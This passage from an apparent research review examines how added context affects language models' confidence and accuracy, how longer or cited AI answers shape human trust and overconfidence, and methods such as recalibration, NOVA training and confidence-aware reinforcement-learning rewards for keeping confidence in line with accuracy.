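| None | 85% / 67% | 93% / 73% | 74% / 8% | 92% / 24% |
| Supporting | 94% / 84% | 99% / 92% | 100% / 95% | 99% / 97% |
| Irrelevant | 71% / 53% | 86% / 70% | 77% / 7% | 89% / 20% |
| Misleading | 83% / 57% | 88% / 68% | 93% / 2% | 88% / 17% |

On the science questions, irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy and confidence by the same 14 points. GPT-4o's confidence fell by more than its accuracy did. In both cases, confidence fell enough to reflect the harm done by the extra text. Confidence also fell for both models on the trivia questions. The exception was GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, where confidence rose slightly.

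These results count against the idea that any added text makes a model more confident. They also differ from Qwen2.5-72B's results with irrelevant passages, where accuracy fell but token confidence didn't. GPT-3.5's worst result came from misleading arithmetic explanations, which raised its confidence by 19 points and reduced its already low accuracy. A model that treated the explanation as correct would have no sign that it was using the information badly, so this looks more like reliance on a false explanation than the failure Tsai and colleagues describe.

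Du and colleagues found that models could recite the facts in a long prompt but used them less well. A better test would repeat their experiment and also measure the models' confidence. If confidence stayed level as accuracy fell, that would support the explanation, which is still conjecture for models.

### Evidence for the chosen answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and neglect evidence against it. This could make confidence grow with the amount of information even when the information is useless. Suppose a case file contains five facts that favour an answer and five equally strong ones that oppose it, and a longer file contains ten of each. Either file justifies 50% confidence, but a reader who counts only the favourable facts finds twice as many in the longer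 one.

In their first experiment, 68 people answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered some normally and others after listing every reason they could find for and against each answer. Listing reasons reduced average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7% and raised accuracy from 62.9% to 66.9%, so overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8.

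The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. People chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons and then stated their confidence.

| Reasons written down | Overconfidence when answering normally | Overconfidence after writing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

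Only the group that wrote a reason against their answer became significantly better calibrated, and overconfidence fell much less than in the first experiment. Koriat and colleagues also had to exclude 11 people from that group who wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Their inability to follow the instruction fits the theory fairly well.

Writing a supporting reason did not make people more confident. According to the theory, this is because they had already thought of one. But the result also means that drawing attention to favourable evidence doesn't always raise confidence. New favourable facts might, but this experiment didn't supply any.

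A model might also give too much weight to answers it already favours. Kawada and Kellis tested something close to this by comparing the probabilities of a model's answers before and after an outside source proposed one. Models adopted a proposed answer more readily when they already favoured it, but an ideal reader would too. If that reader starts with odds of 4 to 1 for one answer over another, new evidence multiplies those odds, so the initial preference still counts in full.

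On arithmetic problems, the models gave their initial odds only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight an ideal reader would. At a weight of 0.5, initial odds of 4 to 1 count as only 2 to 1. The models therefore moved away from their initial leanings too easily, which is nearly the opposite of sticking to a chosen answer. But these were single proposals, and a model that has already written down an answer may behave differently.

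### Answers presented as the model's own

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested how making an answer look like the model's own affects the model's confidence in it. They gave models multiple-choice questions and presented one of the four options either as the model's reply or in the user's message. They then asked the model how likely that answer was to be right, and repeated this for every option.

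The six models were small and large versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They assigned higher confidence to answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 points when measured by the probability of "True", 18 by a stated percentage and 27 by a verbal scale. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points.

Only one of the four options could be right, so a model's confidence across them should have added up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, so average confidence in an option was about 25 to 54 percentage points too high. When they appeared as the user's answers, the total ranged from 135% to 243%, so average confidence was about 9 to 36 points too high.

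The researchers had chosen the answers, so the bias can't come from reasons the model had gathered for its choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that it was confident in that answer. This would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer itself. One prompt also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the answer's position in the conversation may not be the only cause.

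Even the totals for the user's answers were well above 100%. One possible reason, based on Koriat's theory, is that a model evaluating one option at a time may find some support for each.

The bias towards a model's own answers is well tested, but it explains why confidence is high better than why it rises. If the bias adds 18 points both before and after a search, it doesn't widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. The bias could raise confidence when the added context is mostly the model's own earlier answers and reasoning. This might help explain why including the earlier conversation made Llama 3.1 8B so much more confident in the experiment with objecting users, but nobody has tested the connection.

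### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme or striking the evidence is, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation. Weight is how reliable it is, such as the credibility of the letter's writer. Tversky (1990), reporting on this work in *Decision Under Conflict*, argues that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight. He and Griffin published the work in full in 1992.

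For example, suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads in three tosses therefore give odds of 1.5³, or 77% confidence. Ten heads in 17 tosses give the same odds, because both have three more heads than tails. But 100% heads looks more impressive than 59%, so people tend to be too confident after the three tosses and not confident enough after the 17.

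This explanation predicts that more information can also leave people underconfident, because a large body of moderate evidence has high weight and low strength. It can explain Oskamp's results only if the later instalments made the picture of the person more striking, perhaps by adding vivid details, without making it more reliable. Tversky and Griffin found a similar contrast when people predicted how players would behave in a game, with people overconfident about players they had met only briefly and slightly underconfident about themselves.

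Kim and colleagues tested how the strength of evidence affects GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using passages that all contained the right answer to a science question. The models stated higher confidence when the passage cited an authoritative source instead of an anonymous post, or gave more detail, but they were more accurate with the anonymous and less detailed passages. When the passages described recent findings or controlled experiments, both stated confidence and accuracy rose. The models' token confidence, unlike their stated confidence, didn't rise with stronger evidence.

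The result for detail fits Tversky's explanation, but the result for sources doesn't, because credibility is part of the weight of evidence and the models' stated confidence changed with it. A careful reader would also trust an authority more than an anonymous post. That caution couldn't help in this experiment, because the anonymous posts were always right.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models use reliability when two sources disagree. They told each model how often the sources had been right and asked which source had the better record. In a separate conversation, they asked which source's account to accept. They then swapped the two records and measured how much each model's choices changed.

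| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

Qwen3.8-27B could identify the more reliable source, but this didn't affect its choice, while GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record. GPT-5.4 relied much more on whether the reports were independent, which changed its choices by 70 points in another part of the test. So some models neglect one sign of reliability but use another, and the results differ by model. Zhang and colleagues measured choices, not confidence, and their experiment had no especially striking evidence to compete with the records, so it tests only half of Tversky's explanation.

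### Phrases that go with high confidence

Some phrases in a model's reasoning can also accompany high confidence without making the answer more accurate. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* searched for such phrases in the reasoning of seven open models, measuring confidence as the probability of the chosen option after that reasoning.

In one model, fragments such as "options hmm" and "option wait" were associated with higher confidence, although a person would read them as signs of doubt. Words such as "stuck" and "subtract" were associated with lower confidence. The phrases linked to confidence only partly overlapped with those linked to accuracy. Some associations probably reflect the subject of the problem rather than the wording, since fragments such as "km upstream" occur mainly in mathematics problems.

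To test for a causal effect, the researchers told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other. The clearest case was Phi-4-mini, whose ECE fell from 28.5% to 12.8% while its accuracy stayed near 66%. Qwen2.5's ECE also fell, but its accuracy rose from 27% to 50%, which alone could explain the drop in ECE.

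If the phrases cause overconfidence, encouraging them should have made calibration worse. The paper concludes that doing so did make the models more overconfident, but its figures show that ECE fell in five of the seven models. Phi-4-mini's accuracy dropped to 24.5% and its ECE was 13.2%, so its average confidence was at most about 38%. Such low confidence would be unlikely if the phrases raised it. Both the instruction to avoid the phrases and the instruction to use them may have changed how the models reasoned, and the phrases themselves may have mattered less.

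Wording cues have therefore been only partly tested as an explanation, and the results are mixed. Added documents could raise a model's confidence by leading it to write more of these phrases, but the experiment added no documents.

### Could high confidence make a model stop looking?

If confidence affects what a model does next, inflated confidence could also keep its accuracy down. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects abstention. They made GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option factual questions, then asked the same questions again and allowed it to abstain. Its token confidence from the first round, adjusted to match accuracy on other questions, predicted when it would abstain. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

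They then changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They compared the model's internal activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with its activity on questions where the preference was weak. To raise confidence, they added the difference to the model's activity on 500 other questions, and to lower it, they subtracted the difference. Between the strongest reduction in confidence and the strongest increase, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, while accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Per 100 questions, right answers rose from about 20 to 50 and wrong answers from about 14 to 43.

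This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it commits to an answer, but it is harder to say whether that thing is confidence. The researchers derived the change from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so the change may have acted partly on that preference directly. They attributed 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for abstaining, but their measure of confidence included the probability of the abstention option, which is very close to the behaviour they were trying to explain.

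In another test, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to ask a better-informed model for help when their confidence was below a given threshold. The models' choices depended on their confidence as well as the threshold. Asking for help resembles an agent's decision to search again, but it ended work on the question, so the experiment didn't show whether confidence affects how long a model keeps searching.

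Suppose an agent searches until it is 77% confident. It finds a report that has a 70% chance of being right, so it searches again and finds a copy of that report. If it counts the copy as independent evidence, its confidence rises to 84.5% and it stops, though it still has a 30% chance of being wrong. An agent that recognised the copy would stay at 70% and keep searching, and might find a second source. Counting the copy as independent can therefore raise confidence while preventing a gain in accuracy.

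No experiment has tested this whole chain in a model. In the study by Hong and colleagues, more confident students asked for fewer additional symptoms, which fits the idea. Higher confidence may also be why added text made models check their work less. But most agents tested on questions about Korea searched more before wrong answers, so stopping early was probably not their usual problem. A direct test would raise or lower a search agent's internal confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma, then measure how many searches it makes and how often it misses evidence that another search would have found.

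## How do people respond to longer and better-sourced AI answers?

A model with more documents in its context can write a longer answer and cite more sources. Users can see the length and the citations even when they can't see the model's confidence, and they may assume that a longer answer with more citations is more likely to be right.

In experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Citations usually raised trust, though accurate sources also helped some people reject wrong answers. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Some experiments measured people's confidence in the model's answer, while others measured confidence in their own final answer or general trust in a text.

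### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from token probabilities. They then showed people the question, the model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

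The table covers the first experiment, in which 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | ECE, model's confidence | ECE, people's confidence | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the exam questions, people's error was mostly overconfidence in the model. For all three models, people were only slightly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

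The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence, though it can't explain the low AUROC. The researchers included many questions on which the model was unsure, in order to cover every level of model confidence. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so a person who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed 22 points overconfident.

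In a second experiment, 179 people read answers with long, short or no explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Answers without explanations gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. The models' answers were already set, so length couldn't affect accuracy. People's AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers.

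This is close to Oskamp's result, but the readers knew little about the subjects. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A physics teacher might get more out of a long explanation of a physics answer. People who considered themselves knowledgeable weren't reliably better at judging the answers, but few of them may have been real experts.

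### Explanations and clickable sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separately varied whether an AI's responses included explanations and sources. The 308 participants each answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI system, Theta, which was right half the time. ChatGPT wrote the explanations. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and were real and generally accurate.

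In the table, the last two columns average the results for Theta's right and wrong responses.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 4.7 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.4 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 5.5 |
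| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.7 |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. People also rated the explanations about equally good at justifying wrong answers (5.51 out of 7) and right ones (5.52). ChatGPT was told to defend whichever answer it was given, so it made the best case it could for the wrong answers too.

Sources had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. When Theta was wrong, people's confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.9 to 5.4. Some of this rise was justified, because more people had correctly rejected Theta's answer.

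Adding an explanation to the sources raised confidence again, while accuracy fell by about a point. This resembles Oskamp's pattern, although the drop in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. The confidence ratings aren't probabilities, so they don't measure how overconfident people were.

Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't open any sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so reading them may not explain the whole difference.

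People also overlooked contradictions inside the explanations. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, although its explanation put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, making Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong responses whose explanations contained contradictions, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of this gap.

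In a smaller preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then repeated the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. Confidence rose in 19 of the 47 repeated tasks and fell in 8, but people changed their answers in only 3, each time from wrong to right. Some said they became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times or because they had more information in general. A model that repeats its answer provides little new evidence, so these people may have treated repetition as confirmation, as some models do.

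### Citations that few people check

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of references on a much larger sample of 4,927 people, representative of American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

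References raised trust whether or not they were valid, but each invalid version had only one broken or irrelevant link, which a reader could easily miss. The experiment measured trust and did not test whether people could tell true claims from false ones. Because the text was the same with and without references, the references themselves must have raised trust, but this doesn't establish that people trusted the answers too much. People trusted the same text less when they believed AI had produced it than when it looked like ordinary search results.

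In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had no citations, one or five. Some people got citations to web pages that a search had found for their answer, while others got irrelevant ones, picked at random from the pages for earlier participants' questions.

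People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. People checked citations on only 10% of the answers that had them, by moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.6 and 7.7 out of 10).

The two experiments can be reconciled because anyone who looks will notice an irrelevant web address but can easily miss one bad link among several good ones. Neither experiment supports the idea that citations affect only people who read them.

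People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, so a longer list of sources may not make users more confident. The type of question may matter more. Li and Aral found a significant increase in trust on only three of their nine topics. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared a better and a worse answer to the same question, before and after seeing extra information about both. Naming the sources increased trust the most on factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored sources on subjective ones. They didn't always trust the better answer more.

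### Advice that raises accuracy and overconfidence

Even a bare AI answer can make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people yes-or-no reasoning questions. Without help, they were 70% confident and right 66% of the time, so they were overconfident by only about 4 points.

In a second experiment, people answered a question, stated their confidence and then had a chance to revise both. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others saw the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither.

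Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. It also increased their overconfidence by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Their confidence must therefore have risen by about 10 or 11 points in the first group and 13 to 15 in the second, more than their gain in accuracy justified.

Showing people the model's confidence made them more overconfident without significantly improving their accuracy. This makes sense, because the models were overconfident by at least 20 points on average. People's overconfidence rose most on questions where they had been unsure. When they saw both the model's answer and its confidence, their accuracy on these questions rose by 12 points, but their overconfidence rose by 14 points. People who were already fairly confident hardly changed.

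More accurate answers don't always make up for the added overconfidence. Sun and colleagues show with a mathematical model that people who decide how much money to invest based on their confidence may lose more from the added overconfidence than they gain from the added accuracy.

In a small study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy and confidence by similar amounts, 29% and 25% relative to the levels without them. The volunteers rated their confidence on a four-point scale, so it isn't clear whether it matched their accuracy. But the result suggests that explanations can help when readers can apply the reasoning in them.

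### Reading the model's reasoning

Some chatbots also show the reasoning they produce before an answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people use a chatbot to help solve ten logic problems of the kind used for American law-school admission. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning.

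| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Average confidence | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| Confidence minus accuracy (points) | 19 | 22 | 27 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

People who saw the full reasoning were the most overconfident, because they solved fewer problems than the others but rated themselves about as highly. Fernandes and colleagues write in one passage that full reasoning inflates people's confidence in their own performance, but their figures show that confidence hardly changed.

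The lower scores may not be due to the reasoning itself. The full-reasoning group used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The researchers picked problems on which both models scored the same, five out of ten, but participants could ask follow-up questions, which GPT-5 may have answered better. The full-reasoning group also had to press a button to see the final answer.

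The comparison between the two GPT-5 groups is fairer. Adding summaries of the reasoning raised people's trust in the chatbot, but it had no significant effect on how many problems they solved, how many they thought they had solved or how overconfident they were.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A few words of doubt may lower people's confidence in an AI answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw responses presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine but based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the responses were wrong. In two groups, half of the responses opened with doubt, either personal ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could also search the internet.

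| | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | AI, "I'm not sure" | AI, "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Did their own internet search | 93% | 19% | 27% | 23% |

Personal expressions of doubt lowered agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal expressions had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant.

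People who saw the AI's responses without any expressions of doubt were 10 points less accurate than people without AI but just as confident in their own answers, so the AI must have made them more overconfident. Their searching less probably explains much of this, since nearly everyone without AI looked for the answer themselves.

The researchers chose at random which responses would express doubt, so the doubt didn't indicate which ones were wrong. It still helped because half of the responses were wrong, so people benefited from being more cautious in general. In the "I'm not sure" group, doubt raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with a more accurate system, random doubt would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 74% of the time.

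Expressions of doubt should be more useful when they reflect the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this using judgments they had already collected from people who read explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence. They kept only the judgments of explanations whose wording matched the model's token confidence. For GPT-3.5, the ECE of people's confidence fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and their AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high that gave the best results on the same data. But the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

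The matched wording didn't make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one. People in the medical experiment could look up the answer, which may be why doubt improved their accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which displaying a system's confidence also made people's trust better calibrated but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

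Other warnings have had mixed effects. Li and Aral coloured parts of an answer to show where the AI was more or less certain. The colouring lowered trust even when it marked high certainty as well as low. A general explanation of how AI search works had no effect on average. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) likewise found that explaining how language models work had no significant effect on people's trust in them for health information or on people's confidence in deciding whether to rely on them.

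### From the amount of context to a person's decision

None of these experiments tests the full sequence in which more context changes a model's confidence and that confidence changes a person's decision. The researchers varied what people saw, but not how much context the model received. Ding and colleagues, for example, added the citations after ChatGPT had written its answer, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues attached sources from one system to explanations from another.

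Adding citations to an unchanged answer was a good way to isolate their effect, but it left out a benefit of real retrieval. A model that reads relevant documents before it answers is more likely to be right, so some of the extra trust in an answer with sources may be justified, though this experiment can't measure how much.

Separate studies provide evidence about how retrieval affects answers and how answers affect people's confidence. Retrieval can change answer length, so *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), a study of radiology questions, compared the lengths of right and wrong answers separately for models with and without retrieval. Steyvers and colleagues showed that answer length affects people's confidence. Sun and colleagues showed that people become more overconfident when they see an overconfident model's stated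 confidence.

But these parts may not combine into one large effect. People learned little about the model's confidence from ordinary explanations, so they might not notice a rise in token confidence unless the system displays a number or changes its wording. The length of an answer could also affect users even when the model's confidence hasn't changed.

A direct test would give a model different numbers of documents for the same questions and record its accuracy and confidence each time. Researchers would then randomly assign the answers to readers, who would make a decision with something at stake, such as a bet on whether the answer is right. Some readers would see the answers cut to the same length and without citations, which would show how much readers respond to what the model learned from the documents and how much to the length and citations.

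## What keeps a model's confidence in line with its accuracy?

A model's expressions of doubt help users most when they match its chance of being right. Researchers have tried to improve this match by correcting the confidence after the model states it, training the model, choosing documents more carefully and changing how they ask for confidence.

Of the methods tried on models that read documents or search, training has had the best results, but nearly all of the models trained had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the prompt also helped larger models such as GPT-4o, though those tests used questions without added documents.

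### Correcting the number afterwards

The easiest remedy is to adjust a model's stated confidence without changing the model. If a model is right 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, a correction fitted on questions with known answers replaces every 90% with 60%. The correction doesn't change the answers, so accuracy stays the same. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a correction of this kind cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.618 to 0.029 on factual questions that the model answered from memory.

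A fixed correction to a model's stated confidence works only if answers with the same stated confidence remain equally accurate. Added context can change their accuracy, as misleading passages did for Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose that answers stated at 90% are right 90% of the time with good documents and 40% with bad ones. If both are equally common, the best single correction replaces 90% with 65%. This matches the average accuracy, but it is 25 points too low with good documents and 25 points too high with bad ones. If bad documents become rarer, 65% will also be too low on average.

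Temperature scaling is the best-known fixed correction. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, the temperature. A temperature of 1.5 turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 4.3 to 1, so 90% confidence becomes 81%. When Xuan and colleagues applied this temperature to their search agent built on Qwen2.5-3B, its ECE on Natural Questions fell only from 0.528 to 0.500. A temperature fitted to the data might have done better. But no temperature could have improved the agent's AUROC of 0.600, because applying the same formula to every answer doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

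A confidence correction could work better if it depended on the documents. For example, a system could use Joren and colleagues' check for sufficient context to apply a different correction when the documents don't contain enough information to answer the question.

### Training a model to judge its documents

Liu and colleagues, who measured the damage from misleading passages, built their training method, NOVA, on three rules. A model should answer from memory when passages contradict each other, and also when no passage helps. When only some passages are irrelevant, its answer and confidence should be the same as if those passages weren't there.

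To make training examples, the researchers gave each model questions from HotpotQA, each with three passages. Some sets had a supporting passage and at least one misleading passage, some had a supporting passage and unhelpful passages, and some had only unhelpful passages. The model wrote several responses to each question. In each response, it judged the passages individually and as a group, then gave an answer and stated its confidence.

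The researchers kept the responses that judged the passages correctly and followed the rules. From these, they chose the one whose confidence was closest to 100% if the answer was right, or to 0% if it was wrong. They fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 of these self-written examples. The table shows ECE for stated confidence, averaged over four datasets.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | After NOVA training |
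|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek version of Llama 8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek version of Qwen 7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 |

Training cut ECE by 10.9 percentage points on average. The reduction was 8.0 points in a second test, which Liu and colleagues call out-of-distribution, although it differed only in giving the models five passages instead of three. In a harder test that used real search results from Wikipedia, ECE fell by 15 or 19 points, depending on the search method.

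Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points in three of the models but fell by about 5% in Llama, so Llama's better calibration can't have come from better answers. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence must have fallen by roughly 20 points.

Putting the rules in the prompt achieved about half of the reduction without any training. But AUROC fell in three of the four models, meaning their confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right, whereas training raised it in all four. Training on only the answers and confidence scores, without the passage judgments, left both DeepSeek versions worse calibrated than before, which suggests that learning to judge the passages matters.

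### Should a model fall back on its memory?

The rule for contradictory passages is the hardest to defend, because one of the passages may be right. In the *Simpsons* example, NOVA training lowered Llama's confidence from 80% to a much more sensible 10%. But one passage named the right planet, and a model that sets the passages aside can't use it. A model can sometimes recognise an answer that it couldn't recall. In Chhikara's test, GPT-4o's accuracy doubled when the prompt listed the options.

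The rule also covers a passage that contradicts the model's memory. Suppose the memory is right with probability *m* and the document with probability *d*, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. The document alone is right with probability *d*(1 − *m*), and the memory alone with probability *m*(1 − *d*). The first is larger whenever *d* is larger than *m*, so the model should follow whichever source is more reliable. If the memory is right 56% of the time and the document 90%, the document is right in 80% of disagreements and the memory in 11%.

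Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, measured how much documents help and hurt six open models. The models answered trivia questions with no document, a correct one, one edited to support a wrong answer, and an irrelevant one. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of documents that must be correct for the models to do better with them than from memory, assuming every document is either correct or misleading.

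| Model | No document | Correct | Misleading | Irrelevant | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 57.9% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1% | 84.5% | 31.4% | 46.5% | 56% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 83.3% | 34.0% | 51.6% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8% | 85.6% | 33.2% | 48.8% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 30.1% | 29.3% | 26% |

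Qwen2.5-3B could benefit even from a collection in which most documents are wrong. Gemma needs a more accurate collection because it already answers more questions correctly without documents. The other two NOVA rules do better here, because an irrelevant document lowered every model's accuracy by 2 to 15 points, and ignoring it would have avoided the loss.

NOVA's designers defend the rule for contradictory passages as a cautious choice, but a model's memory can't help with private information. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) introduces a test with conflicting documents about invented companies, in which some documents are outdated or deliberately false. Because the model has no memory of these companies, it can only weigh the documents against each other or lower its confidence.

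### Rewarding honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train search agents that write a confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, next to each answer. They compared two kinds of reward. The Brier-based reward, which comes from earlier work on models without tools, subtracts a penalty for the distance between confidence and outcome:

- Right answer: 1 − λ(1 − *q*)²
- Wrong answer: −λ*q*²

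The margin-separated reward, their own design, guarantees that every right answer earns more than any wrong one:

- Right answer: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *q*)²]
- Wrong answer: −β₂*q*²

With all the weights set to 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Brier-based | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 90% | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.81 | −0.81 |

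Under the Brier-based reward, a right answer at 0% confidence earns no more than a wrong one, so an agent can avoid every penalty by answering carelessly and stating 0%. An honest attempt at a hard question, with a 20% chance of success, earns only 0.04 on average, so the agent has little reason to make one. The margin-separated reward gives 0.24 for the same attempt.

The margin-separated reward also favours honest confidence if its two weights are equal. Let *p* be the true chance of being right and β the common weight. The expected reward is

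*p*[1 + β(1 − (1 − *q*)²)] − (1 − *p*)β*q*².

The slope of the expected reward with respect to *q* is 2β(*p* − *q*), so the reward rises while *q* is below *p*, falls once *q* is above it, and is highest at *q* = *p*. With β = 1 and a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 1.19 if the agent states 70%, but 1.15 if it states 50% or 90%. This result requires equal weights on right and wrong answers. If the weight on wrong answers were twice the weight on right answers, the best confidence to state would be 54%.

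With equal weights, the margin-separated reward is (1 + β) times a Brier-based reward with λ = β/(1 + β), so β = 1 corresponds to λ = 1/2. Its advantage over a Brier-based reward with λ = 1 comes from giving accuracy more weight relative to confidence.

The researchers trained three open models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on 1,000 questions from another dataset. Each cell shows accuracy, then ECE.

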